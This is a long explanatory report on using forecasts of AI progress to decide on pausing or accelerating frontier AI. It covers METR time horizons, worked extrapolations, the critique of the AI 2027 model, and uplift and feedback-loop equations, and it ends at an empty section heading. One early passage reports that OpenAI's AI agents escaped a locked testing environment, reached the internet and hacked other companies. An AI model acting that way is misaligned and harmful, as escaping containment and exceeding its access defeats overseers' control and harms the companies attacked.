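# Using Forecasts of AI Progress to Decide Whether and When to Pause or Accelerate

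## What is being forecast and what is being decided

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. A handful of companies build them, and governments, those companies and their critics disagree about whether the work should speed up, slow down or stop for a while. Much of the disagreement stems from different expectations about when AI will gain particular abilities. Two people with the same hopes and fears will want different things from a government this year if one expects AI to take over the work of AI researchers next autumn and the other expects it in the 2040s. AI forecasting means estimating when AI will gain abilities that no system yet has, and stating how uncertain those estimates are.

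The options are to pause, pace or accelerate frontier AI development. A pause halts increases in frontier capability, for a set time or until some condition holds. Pacing limits how fast capability rises without stopping it. Acceleration means developing frontier AI faster, or removing whatever slows it. People use these words loosely in public debate, and "pacing" often includes pauses.

### Who can act, and what each choice would stop

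A company can pause its own work without anyone else's permission. OpenAI did so in July 2026, after its AI agents escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its own model training. AI companies had also made promises before any breach. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* lists several, including Anthropic's 2023 commitment to "pause the scaling" of its models if they outpaced its safeguards.

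Competition discourages a company from stopping alone, because it would fall behind those that continue. Heads of laboratories therefore tend to make conditional offers. Early in 2026, Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries would pause too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he favored trying to slow down if other countries did (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). The companies could also make an agreement among themselves, as the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged in a letter on the New York State Assembly's site (2026). However, an agreement among competitors to hold back a product may conflict with antitrust law.

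A national government can bind every company in its territory. The most detailed account of what it might order is *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. In the simplest version of a pause, companies would have to use all their compute (the chips that train and run AI) to serve existing models to outside customers, so they would stop training new frontier models. Customers would keep the AI they already have, and companies would still earn money from it. Some progress would continue, because companies could stockpile training data for later and engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

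Pacing allows more options. One of the group's proposals would reserve at least 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research that companies must publish, leaving about 5% for making models more capable. Another would let companies use AI in their own AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. This second rule is useful when people disagree about the future, because it slows progress a great deal if AI is doing most of the research and hardly at all if AI is contributing little.

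The best-known appeal of 2026 started from the fact that no single government can regulate every AI developer. On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier"; by early August the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the commentator Mowshowitz, reprints the full text. According to the statement, the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If they are, capability may rise faster than people can understand or control the resulting systems, and society may need to buy time, but competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone.

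The signers asked for the means of slowing down but left open whether anyone should use them, so people with quite different expectations could sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival requires a coordinated slowdown. His colleague Dean Ball wrote that he did not know whether or when one would be necessary, only that it would be negligent to have no plan. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Mowshowitz quotes an early tally of 546 signers at Anthropic, 350 at OpenAI and 199 at Google, or about 4% of the three companies' combined staff, with senior people heavily represented. This support is good evidence that many insiders want the option, but much weaker evidence about when automated research will arrive, since the statement contains no dates or data.

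A year of delay is more useful at some times than at others. A pause in 2019, when GPT-2 was the best-known language model, would have achieved very little because there was hardly anything to study. The AI Futures Project argues that extra time is most valuable late, when haste is most dangerous and AI systems are good enough to help with safety research. Pausing early also delays the benefits of AI and loses ground to rivals who did not stop. But waiting for the ideal moment is only possible for someone who can recognize it and has the tools ready, and those tools take time to build. Weighing each of these considerations requires estimating when particular abilities will arrive.

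### Milestones, timelines and takeoff

People have used "artificial general intelligence" to mean so many different things that careful forecasters now prefer narrower milestones. The milestones that matter most for this debate come from the AI Futures Project, which frames two of them as a choice a company might face.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines an Automated Coder (AC) as AI capable enough that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The choice is hypothetical, and an AI can meet the definition while still being worse than people at some parts of the job.

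A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) passes a harder version of the same test. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the threshold as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Besides writing code, a researcher needs research taste, the field's term for the judgment to pick directions, choose experiments and learn from the results.

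Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, including AI research. Under the working test in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), such a system could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. The same model defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks is twice as large as the best humans' lead over the median professional. Both definitions are rough, and the group admits that the model's step from research ability to general ability is rougher still.

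A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated ability. Takeoff is the period from AI that automates AI research to AI far beyond human experts, and a takeoff forecast estimates how long that period lasts. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, makes the same distinction in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), offering its model as a guide to when AC or SAR will arrive and not to what happens afterward. AI might automate research soon and then improve slowly, or automate it late and then improve very fast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) found people using "timeline" for the arrival of a capability, for its effects on the physical world, and for the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. Those might be years apart, so it helps to check which one a given timeline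 refers to.

Most of the argument is about SAR because reaching it could speed up all later AI progress. Until then, progress depends on a limited supply of human researchers. Afterward, each generation of AI could do the research that produces the next, with fewer people in a position to notice a mistake, and the time left for governments to respond might shrink from years to months. Whether this would happen is disputed. It depends largely on whether AI's research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find, and on how much shortages of compute for experiments slow research. In 38% of runs in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 simulations, better research taste was enough by itself to make each doubling of the speed-up come faster than the last. The question became more pressing in November 2026, when METR estimated that Anthropic was already making progress at about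 twice its historical rate.

### Reading an uncertain date

A timeline is a probability distribution, so a single year leaves out most of the information in it. The table shows an invented forecast for the arrival of SAR.

| Years from now | Chance of arrival in that period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 35% |
| 3 | 12% | 47% |
| 4 | 10% | 57% |
| 5 | 8% | 65% |
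| 6 to 10 | 15% (3% a year) | 80% |
| 11 to 20 | 10% (1% a year) | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | 100% |

The mode is the single most likely year, here year 2, though the chance of arrival in that year is only 25%. The median is the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%. It falls later, in year 4, because the distribution has a long tail of later dates. Other percentiles work the same way. The 10th is the end of year 1, and the 90th is the end of year 20.

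Real forecasts typically have this lopsided shape. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the AI Futures Project's model, put his 10th percentile for AC in mid-2027, his median in mid-2032 and his 90th percentile in 2085. The gap between his median and his 90th percentile was more than fifty years, compared with five years between his 10th percentile and his median. He has since moved his dates much earlier.

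News coverage has already confused the mode of a forecast with its median. When Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* (2025), they considered 2027 the most likely year for such AI, but their medians were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) complains that newspapers then compared that mode with the medians in later forecasts and announced a delay. Daniel Kokotajlo's own median had in fact moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, but measuring from 2027 exaggerated the change and made an uncertain forecast look like a confident one that had failed.

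### Positions in late 2026

The most far-reaching proposal before Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on September 23, 2026. It would permanently ban the development or deployment of superintelligence. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level department is running and has set rules and a process for reviewing models. After that, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment. Individual violators could face up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

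*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, or that can disempower humanity. The first test is much looser than the forecasters' definition of superintelligence, so a forecast of TED-AI, or of something short of it, is a better guide to when the ban would apply than a forecast of superintelligence as they define it. The bill's pause would last until an institution is working, however long that takes. Earlier appeals proposed different endpoints. In 2023, more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists asked for a pause of at least six months. The statement that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, reprinted in CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, would prohibit superintelligence until it has strong public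 support and there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely.

Some forecasters want a pause right away. Lifland and colleagues now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows AI development, and they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Mowshowitz reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano also wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that published a long response to the employees' letter, is among those who would pace development only under stated conditions.

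President Trump, by contrast, has resisted calls for more oversight. According to Forkast, his officials co-hosted the meeting where all G20 members endorsed the Carolina Principles, which recommend relying on each sector's existing rules rather than creating new AI regulators. Michael Kratsios, one of the hosts, argued that governments need not treat every new technology as unprecedented. People who want faster development also argue that AI could help fight disease, so delay would harm patients, and that slowing down could let an authoritarian state take the lead. Some of them see even preparing for an international slowdown as a step toward tyranny.

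The camps overlap more than this suggests. Amodei signed the July letter, and Willison notes that he warned the same month about authoritarian governments building models more powerful than American ones. Altman, whom Axios calls a leading proponent of acceleration, has said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so society has time to adapt.

### From evidence to forecast to decision

The evidence consists of benchmark scores, the length of tasks that AI can complete, and the speed-up that researchers get from using AI. Forecasters project these measurements forward to estimate a timeline, then add assumptions about research to estimate a takeoff. These forecasts alone do not settle whether or when to pause or accelerate AI development.

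Suppose a government needs two years to build the means of checking that companies and other countries are keeping to a limit. The last column of the table's invented forecast gives a 35% chance that SAR arrives before those tools are ready, even though the median is year 4. Whether that justifies starting now depends on what the preparation would require, how bad it would be if SAR arrived first, and what rivals would do in the meantime, none of which is in the table. The plan also has to work if SAR doesn't arrive within the two years, which has a 65% chance. Mowshowitz criticizes both plans that need more time than 2027 allows and plans that fail if nothing decisive happens that year. A government can rely less on the date by agreeing in advance on a trigger, a measurable condition that starts or ends a limit. It would then need to be sure that it could measure the condition in time.

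## Projecting the date at which a capability will arrive

Most published timelines come from the same five steps. A forecaster picks a milestone, finds something measurable that rises as AI gets closer to it, decides what level of that measure counts as reaching the milestone, chooses a curve to project the measure from today's level to that one, and puts error bars on each choice. The arithmetic is quick, and nearly all the disagreements are about these choices.

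Forecasters need a measure because they can't directly observe how close AI is to a milestone, such as a company preferring AI over its whole engineering staff. They can measure the length of the programming tasks that AI can finish, plot how it rises over time, and extend the trend.

### How METR measures time horizons

AI forecasters have relied on the time horizon more than on any other measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) proposed it as a way to express AI ability in human terms. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person typically takes on tasks that the model completes half the time.

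In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times contractors who have about five years' experience on average in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They work through self-contained tasks as fast as they can, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times on each task as its length. If nobody has finished a task, or nobody has tried, a researcher estimates its length. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and METR marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.

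In a technical note on its statistics, METR (2026) gives the curve it fits to these results. Slightly rearranged, the formula is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task and p is the AI's chance of completing it. METR fits h and β to the AI's record. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% time horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is always shorter, often by a lot. In March 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and its 80% horizon at little more than one hour, so a horizon is close to meaningless without its success rate.

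People misread a time horizon in other ways too. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the AI works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The person in the comparison is more like a new hire or a freelancer than a colleague who already knows the project.

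### How fast horizons have grown

Wijk and colleagues found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has been faster lately, but how much faster depends on the start date and the tasks the forecaster uses. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228, gives a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. Changing the tasks made the trend steeper because it lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) used the older tasks and found a milder speedup, from a doubling time of about 185 days in 2024 to about 135 in the first part of 2025.

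Since 2024, the length of tasks that AI can finish has doubled about every four months. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues lowered their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). The latest measurements show a slightly shorter doubling time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results on November 20, using a task set with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information in reporting that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months.

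Whether this pace will last depends on its cause. One explanation is reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on problems and is rewarded for success. Companies expanded this kind of training very quickly from a small base. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, argues that growth will slow back toward seven-month doublings in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a large share of computing budgets and companies can no longer multiply it cheaply. The November figures showed no sign of that slowdown, but it still has a year to appear.

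### What goes wrong as the task set fills up

A set of tasks can only measure a model that still fails some of them. By early 2026 the best models were passing so many of METR's tasks that few were still hard enough to measure them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. At four months per doubling, the ends of that interval are more than a year of progress apart. In May METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had.

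METR also knew least about the long tasks, having timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The other 26 had estimated lengths, and METR calculates that such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length about 80% of the time. The tasks listed as longest are probably ranked there partly because their lengths were overestimated, which would inflate the horizons of the strongest models.

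The choice of curve also matters. METR changed the real record of Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the new record was strictly better. The original record included a few failures on very easy tasks, which the formula could fit only by making the whole curve shallower, and this stretched it further to the right. In another check, METR left out the publicly available tasks, and the horizon fell to just over 7 hours, mostly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a handful of public research-engineering problems.

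For extrapolation, the slope of the trend line matters more than its height, and the slope has held up better. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while treating the human completion times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The check could not rule out that METR tended to give harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and bias the slope.

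Some of the fast growth in AI time horizons in 2023 and 2024 may be a poor guide to later growth. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistician's reanalysis, dropped the assumption that multiplying a task's length by a given factor always makes it harder by the same amount. It found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and its successors crossed this easier range in 2023 and 2024. That cannot explain all of the fast growth, because horizons kept doubling quickly after they had passed half an hour.

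### A worked extrapolation

This example uses the 80% time horizon to project when AI will reach the Automated Coder (AC) milestone. It assumes that AI reaches AC when this horizon is one work-year, or 2,000 hours, and that the horizon was 1.5 hours in early 2026. (METR's standard fit gives a lower starting point, but METR found that other reasonable fits can give an 80% figure up to twice as high.) The horizon must grow by a factor of 2,000 / 1.5, or about 1,333, which is 10.4 doublings. If each doubling takes four months, AC arrives after about 3.5 years, in mid-2029. If each takes seven months, it arrives after about 6 years, in early 2032.

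The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change from the base case | Doublings needed | Months needed | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (1.5 hours to 2,000 hours, 4-month doublings) | 10.4 | 42 | Mid-2029 |
| Doublings take 7 months | 10.4 | 73 | Early 2032 |
| Each doubling takes 10% longer than the one before | 10.4 | 68 | Late 2031 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | 10.4 | 27 | Spring 2028 |
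| AC requires three work-years | 12.0 | 48 | Early 2030 |
| AC requires one work-month | 6.8 | 27 | Spring 2028 |
| The 80% horizon started at 3 hours | 9.4 | 38 | Spring 2029 |
| The 50% horizon is the measure, starting at 12 hours | 7.4 | 30 | Mid-2028 |

The doubling time moves the date most, by 31 months, because it affects every remaining doubling. The shape of the curve matters nearly as much. Errors in the start and the target matter less, since being wrong by a factor of two adds or removes only one doubling. In April 2026, for example, Kokotajlo cut his median requirement for AC from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, which brings the date forward by about six months at the fast pace and eleven at the slow one.

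However, the target might be wrong by far more than a factor of three. METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can usually check the answer. Much of the work inside an AI company is not self-contained and is hard to check automatically. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected onto METR's scale with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research work. At 80% success, the projections are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. If AC requires one work-year of that messier work, the forecaster has to add a little over five doublings, which delays the date by almost two years at the fast pace and about three at the slow one. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies, which would lengthen the doubling time too. Part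 of the gap may come from the way Naam obtained the projected horizons, which was to convert scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single number that combines many benchmarks.

Other evidence agrees with Naam's. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged none of the model-designed evaluations useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for employees. Forecasters can still use the trend. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth in areas as different as self-driving and computer use, though from very different starting levels. The rate of improvement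 may therefore carry over to messier work even though the level of performance does not.

Each of these inputs needs a range. A forecaster who thinks that between 8 and 14 doublings remain, at 3 to 7 months each, gets an arrival date between two and just over eight years away. That range exaggerates the uncertainty, because reaching either extreme requires both inputs to be at their lowest or both at their highest. Forecasters usually address this with a simulation. They describe each input as a probability distribution, have a computer draw a value from each and calculate a date, repeat this many thousands of times, and read the median and other percentiles from the results. These percentiles can look more precise than they are, because they depend entirely on the distributions the forecaster chose.

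### The two methods behind AI 2027

The timelines forecast published alongside *AI 2027* in April 2025 was a simulation of this kind. Its milestone, somewhat more demanding than AC, was the superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. Lifland and the other forecasters estimated when it would arrive in two ways.

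In the simpler method, called time-horizon extension, each forecaster gave distributions for the current 80% horizon, the horizon a superhuman coder would need, and the current doubling time. The simulation then extended the horizon along one of several curves. Some runs used an exponential, in which every doubling takes equally long. Others used what the forecasters called a superexponential, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Lifland originally gave the superexponential a 45% chance. With either curve, the simulation also sped up progress as AI took over more of the research.

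The other method, benchmarks and gaps, started from RE-Bench, METR's set of open-ended research-engineering problems. The forecasters estimated when AI would saturate it, meaning reach about the highest score anyone could expect. They then listed the gaps that would remain between such an AI and a superhuman coder. For instance, the AI would have to handle longer tasks and larger, more tangled codebases, and work without the constant feedback a benchmark provides. They estimated how many months of progress it would take to close each gap, and the simulation added the months together. This method accounts for the difference between doing well on a test and doing the job, but hardly any data exist on how long the gaps take to close, so most of the inputs are educated guesses.

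### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long critique of both methods after reading the forecast's code as well as its text.

On the superexponential curve, if the first doubling of the horizon takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months. The horizon becomes infinite after 40 months whatever its starting level, so evidence about how capable AI is today hardly affects the projected date. In the worked example, starting from a horizon a thousand times shorter, about five seconds instead of an hour and a half, would delay AC by 40 months on the ordinary exponential but by only about 9 months on the superexponential.

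titotal also asked what could physically produce such a curve. With the forecast's median settings, the horizon would at some point go from a thousand work-years to ten thousand in about five weeks. That would mean a new model doubling its reliability on the longer tasks a few weeks after its predecessor, in a period too short for much new computing power, data or staff. The superexponential was supposed to describe growth before counting any help from automated research, so AI researchers could not be the explanation either.

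Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, defended the idea of superexponential growth but conceded that the choice of function was "fairly arbitrary". He argued that going from tasks of 100 years to tasks of 1,000 years is probably easier than going from one day to ten, because the skills needed for a 100-year task would mostly suffice for a 1,000-year one. Another reason to expect faster-than-exponential growth is that an AI able to do every task people can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. Lifland wrote that anyone very confident that growth would not be inherently superexponential should consider a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 much less likely, though still more than 10% likely if they accepted the rest of the model. In response, titotal argued that a person who handles a year-long task well can learn what a longer one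 requires as they go, whereas an AI would need more training, which takes time that the curve leaves out.

In the benchmarks and gaps model, the text did not match the code. The text presented an S-shaped curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, and a reader would naturally assume that the saturation date came from it, but the code used the forecasters' own estimates. Lifland replied that they had adjusted the fitted result in light of other considerations, which he considered legitimate, but he accepted that the text should have made this clear. He also admitted that the label "exponential" was unclear, because the simulation sped up those runs as AI automated research, so they were not exponential.

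titotal found a related flaw in that speed-up. The simulation made the overall pace of progress grow exponentially with AI's abilities, and running the same formula backward implies that progress used to be much slower than it was. As a repair, titotal suggested treating progress as the sum of a human part and an AI part, and letting only the AI part grow. Lifland had not examined this point closely when he replied, but thought the model's speed-ups seemed reasonable.

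The most general objection was that many curves fit METR's data. titotal drew six through roughly the same points, each with a plausible story behind it, and they diverged widely soon after the data ended. There are too few points for the fit to show which story is right, so the choice depends on the forecaster's prior beliefs. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that more empirical validation would be desirable but said it was not feasible while including every factor they thought important. They considered their model the least bad one available and invited others to build a better one. titotal would rather have no precise dates than dates that rest on unvalidated parameters, while Lifland thinks that writing the assumptions down lets others criticize them. The critique is good evidence for Lifland's view, since titotal could find the mismatches only because the forecasters had published their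 code.

The reply to the critique included a $500 reward for finding the mistakes. Lifland dropped one of the arguments for superexponential growth and acknowledged that a graph the team had shared on social media did not closely represent a typical run of the model. He also thought it plausible that the model should not have included RE-Bench at all. He and Kokotajlo first wrote that the critique would not significantly change their overall median, but Lifland later edited this to say that it plausibly would. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the old model with the AI Futures Model, which explicitly represents how automated research feeds back into progress.

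The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 provided an early test of the graph. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. A commenter there pointed out that the graph's superexponential line reached 4 hours by the end of the year, and called the result strong evidence against the model. The line did turn out far too high, since even Opus 4.6 managed only about an hour the following February. But by then Lifland no longer stood by the graph as a summary of the model, and the ordinary doubling time was getting shorter. The data ruled out that line but didn't settle whether horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially.

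### FutureSearch's slower estimate

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed a separate estimate to the same 2025 forecast. Its forecasters studied the models with Kokotajlo and Lifland, adapted them, and got a median of 2032 for the superhuman coder, while the other contributors' models gave 2027 or 2028. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* attributes the difference to three things the company expected to slow AI companies down: bottlenecks in research and development, commercial incentives that pull a company away from automating its own research, and government intervention.

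These reasons have little to do with the shape of METR's curve. Two groups used the same framework, but their forecasts differed by about five years because they disagreed about how companies and governments would behave. A year later FutureSearch still considered those obstacles real but was less sure how much delay they would cause, and it moved its median only to 2031.

Some of the gap may also exist because the two groups are answering different questions. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has stated that, in setting its dates, it assumes AI development goes as fast as is technically possible and no government slows it. FutureSearch gives government friction as one reason for its later date. Someone deciding whether to impose a limit needs a forecast that assumes no intervention, as the AI Futures Project's does. A date that allows for intervention can look reassuringly distant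 only because the forecaster expects the government to act.

### Coding uplift and revenue

The first version of the AI Futures Model still relied on METR's measurements. It expressed capability as effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms, and used a required time horizon to calculate how much effective compute AC would take. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) give two reasons they were dissatisfied with this method, both similar to titotal's complaints. They did not know which time horizon corresponded to AC, or whether any finite one did. And people who disagreed about superexponential growth could put the same data into the model and get very different dates.

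Their preferred replacement is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI is no help, so they extrapolate uplift minus one, the part that comes from AI. Kokotajlo's median inputs in August 2026 were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 at AC, and a doubling time of 5 months. Uplift minus one therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts AC in May 2028.

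The doubling time came partly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose answers implied that uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus one therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the later survey followed the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo then raised it to 5 months, deferring to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

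The main reason to prefer uplift over time horizons is that its target is much less uncertain. The full AI Futures Model gives a median uplift of 32 at AC instead of 20, and using that figure in the simple calculation delays the projected date by less than four months. Reasonable people can disagree about the time horizon target by a factor of ten or more. Lifland and colleagues also expect uplift minus one to stay closer to a plain exponential, so the dispute over superexponential growth has less effect on the date.

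Uplift has not been measured reliably. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 falls between a METR study's 1.04 to 1.2, which METR itself considers too low, and the Anthropic survey's 4, which may well be too high. With his other inputs fixed, a current uplift of 1.2 would move AC to about May 2029, and an uplift of 4 would move it to the autumn of 2027. The forecasters have replaced uncertainty about the projection's endpoint with uncertainty about its starting point. This is probably an improvement, because better studies can narrow the uncertainty about current uplift but may never do so for the endpoint.

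Revenue, their third anchor, is easier to observe. It had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, and the index was rising about 15 points a year. The forecasters extended that relationship to guess how much the leading AI company would be earning when it first reached AC. Tying revenue to capability instead of the calendar lets the forecast change if, say, companies build data centers more slowly. But revenue also depends on prices, profit margins and how much computing power a company reserves for customers, none of which measures how well its AI writes code. The forecasters expected revenue growth to slow from tenfold a year and chose a median current growth rate of five to seven times a year.

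When Kokotajlo ran the model with each anchor in turn, all three gave similar dates for AC. This made him somewhat more confident, but it is weak evidence because the same person had chosen the inputs for all three. The group had mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing inputs, but acknowledged that it might still have been subconsciously biased toward its existing views. The dates varied much more between people than between anchors. The August medians for AC were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, whose 90th percentile was in 2070.

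By November 2026, Lifland and colleagues were extrapolating other quantities to forecast when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive. A linear extrapolation of a measure of research taste gave July or September 2027, depending on how they handled uncertainty in the inputs. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work AI had automated gave late 2027, and an exponential fitted to employees' own reports of their speed-up gave mid-2028. These dates fall within about a year of each other, but the last two rely on information from inside a single company, and none of the three calculations accounts for progress speeding up further as AI does more of the research.

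## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

A straight-line extrapolation assumes that progress will continue at its recent pace, so it underestimates future progress if AI is speeding up AI research by a growing amount. Suppose SAR is four years away at the 2024 pace. If AI doubles that pace and the doubling lasts, SAR arrives in two years. If the pace then doubles again after each year's worth of progress, measured at the 2024 pace, the first year's worth takes six months, the second takes three, and all four take just over eleven months. If the doubling is brief, the wait could still be close to four years. A doubled pace today is consistent with all three cases, so forecasters also need to know what caused it and whether that cause reinforces itself.

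### The feedback loop

Models of this feedback usually measure progress in effective compute, the algorithm-adjusted measure that the first AI Futures Model used. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from 2025, defines the increase between two models as a multiple of compute. It is the factor by which a team would have had to scale up its compute to match the newer model with the older model's algorithms, given about three months to adapt them. If the newer model used twice the compute, and its algorithms needed only half as much for the same performance, effective compute rose fourfold. In symbols:

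E = A × C

C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers raise A, and they need both labor (L) and compute for experiments (K) to do it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from an AI safety research group, combines these in what economists call a Cobb-Douglas function:

R = L^s × K^(1−s)

R is research effort and s is the weight of labor. Redwood Research's best guess for s is 0.55, though it considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. At 0.55, doubling the labor without adding compute raises research effort by only 46%.

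Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Leaving out a constant, a simple way to write this is:

growth rate of A = R / A^d

If d is 0.5, for example, each doubling of A takes about 1.4 times as much research effort as the one before. AI closes the loop by adding to the labor. If H is the human workforce, then once AI is doing a good share of the work, roughly:

L = H × E^f

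Now hold the workforce and all the computing power fixed. When A doubles, labor grows by a factor of 2^f and research effort by 2^(s×f), while the next doubling becomes 2^d times harder. Progress therefore speeds up by itself if:

s × f > d

If s is 0.55 and d is 0.5, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency has to multiply research labor by at least about 1.9. If s is instead 0.3, the required multiple rises to 3.2 because experiments are a tighter bottleneck.

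The loop still speeds up progress when it doesn't meet this condition. As long as compute and staff keep growing steadily, progress settles at a constant rate that is higher than it would be without AI's help. If s × f is half of d, the rate is at least twice as high. AI could therefore double the pace of progress without starting a runaway process, so measuring a doubled pace does not show that the condition holds.

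Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought describes the same loop in words: better AI supplies more research labor, which adds to total research effort, which produces better AI. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) also gives reasons the equations could overestimate the speed-up. A shortage of compute might cap it at several times today's pace, however much labor AI supplies. Some algorithms may also emerge only at larger training scales, in which case discoveries would slow down if training compute stopped growing.

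### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

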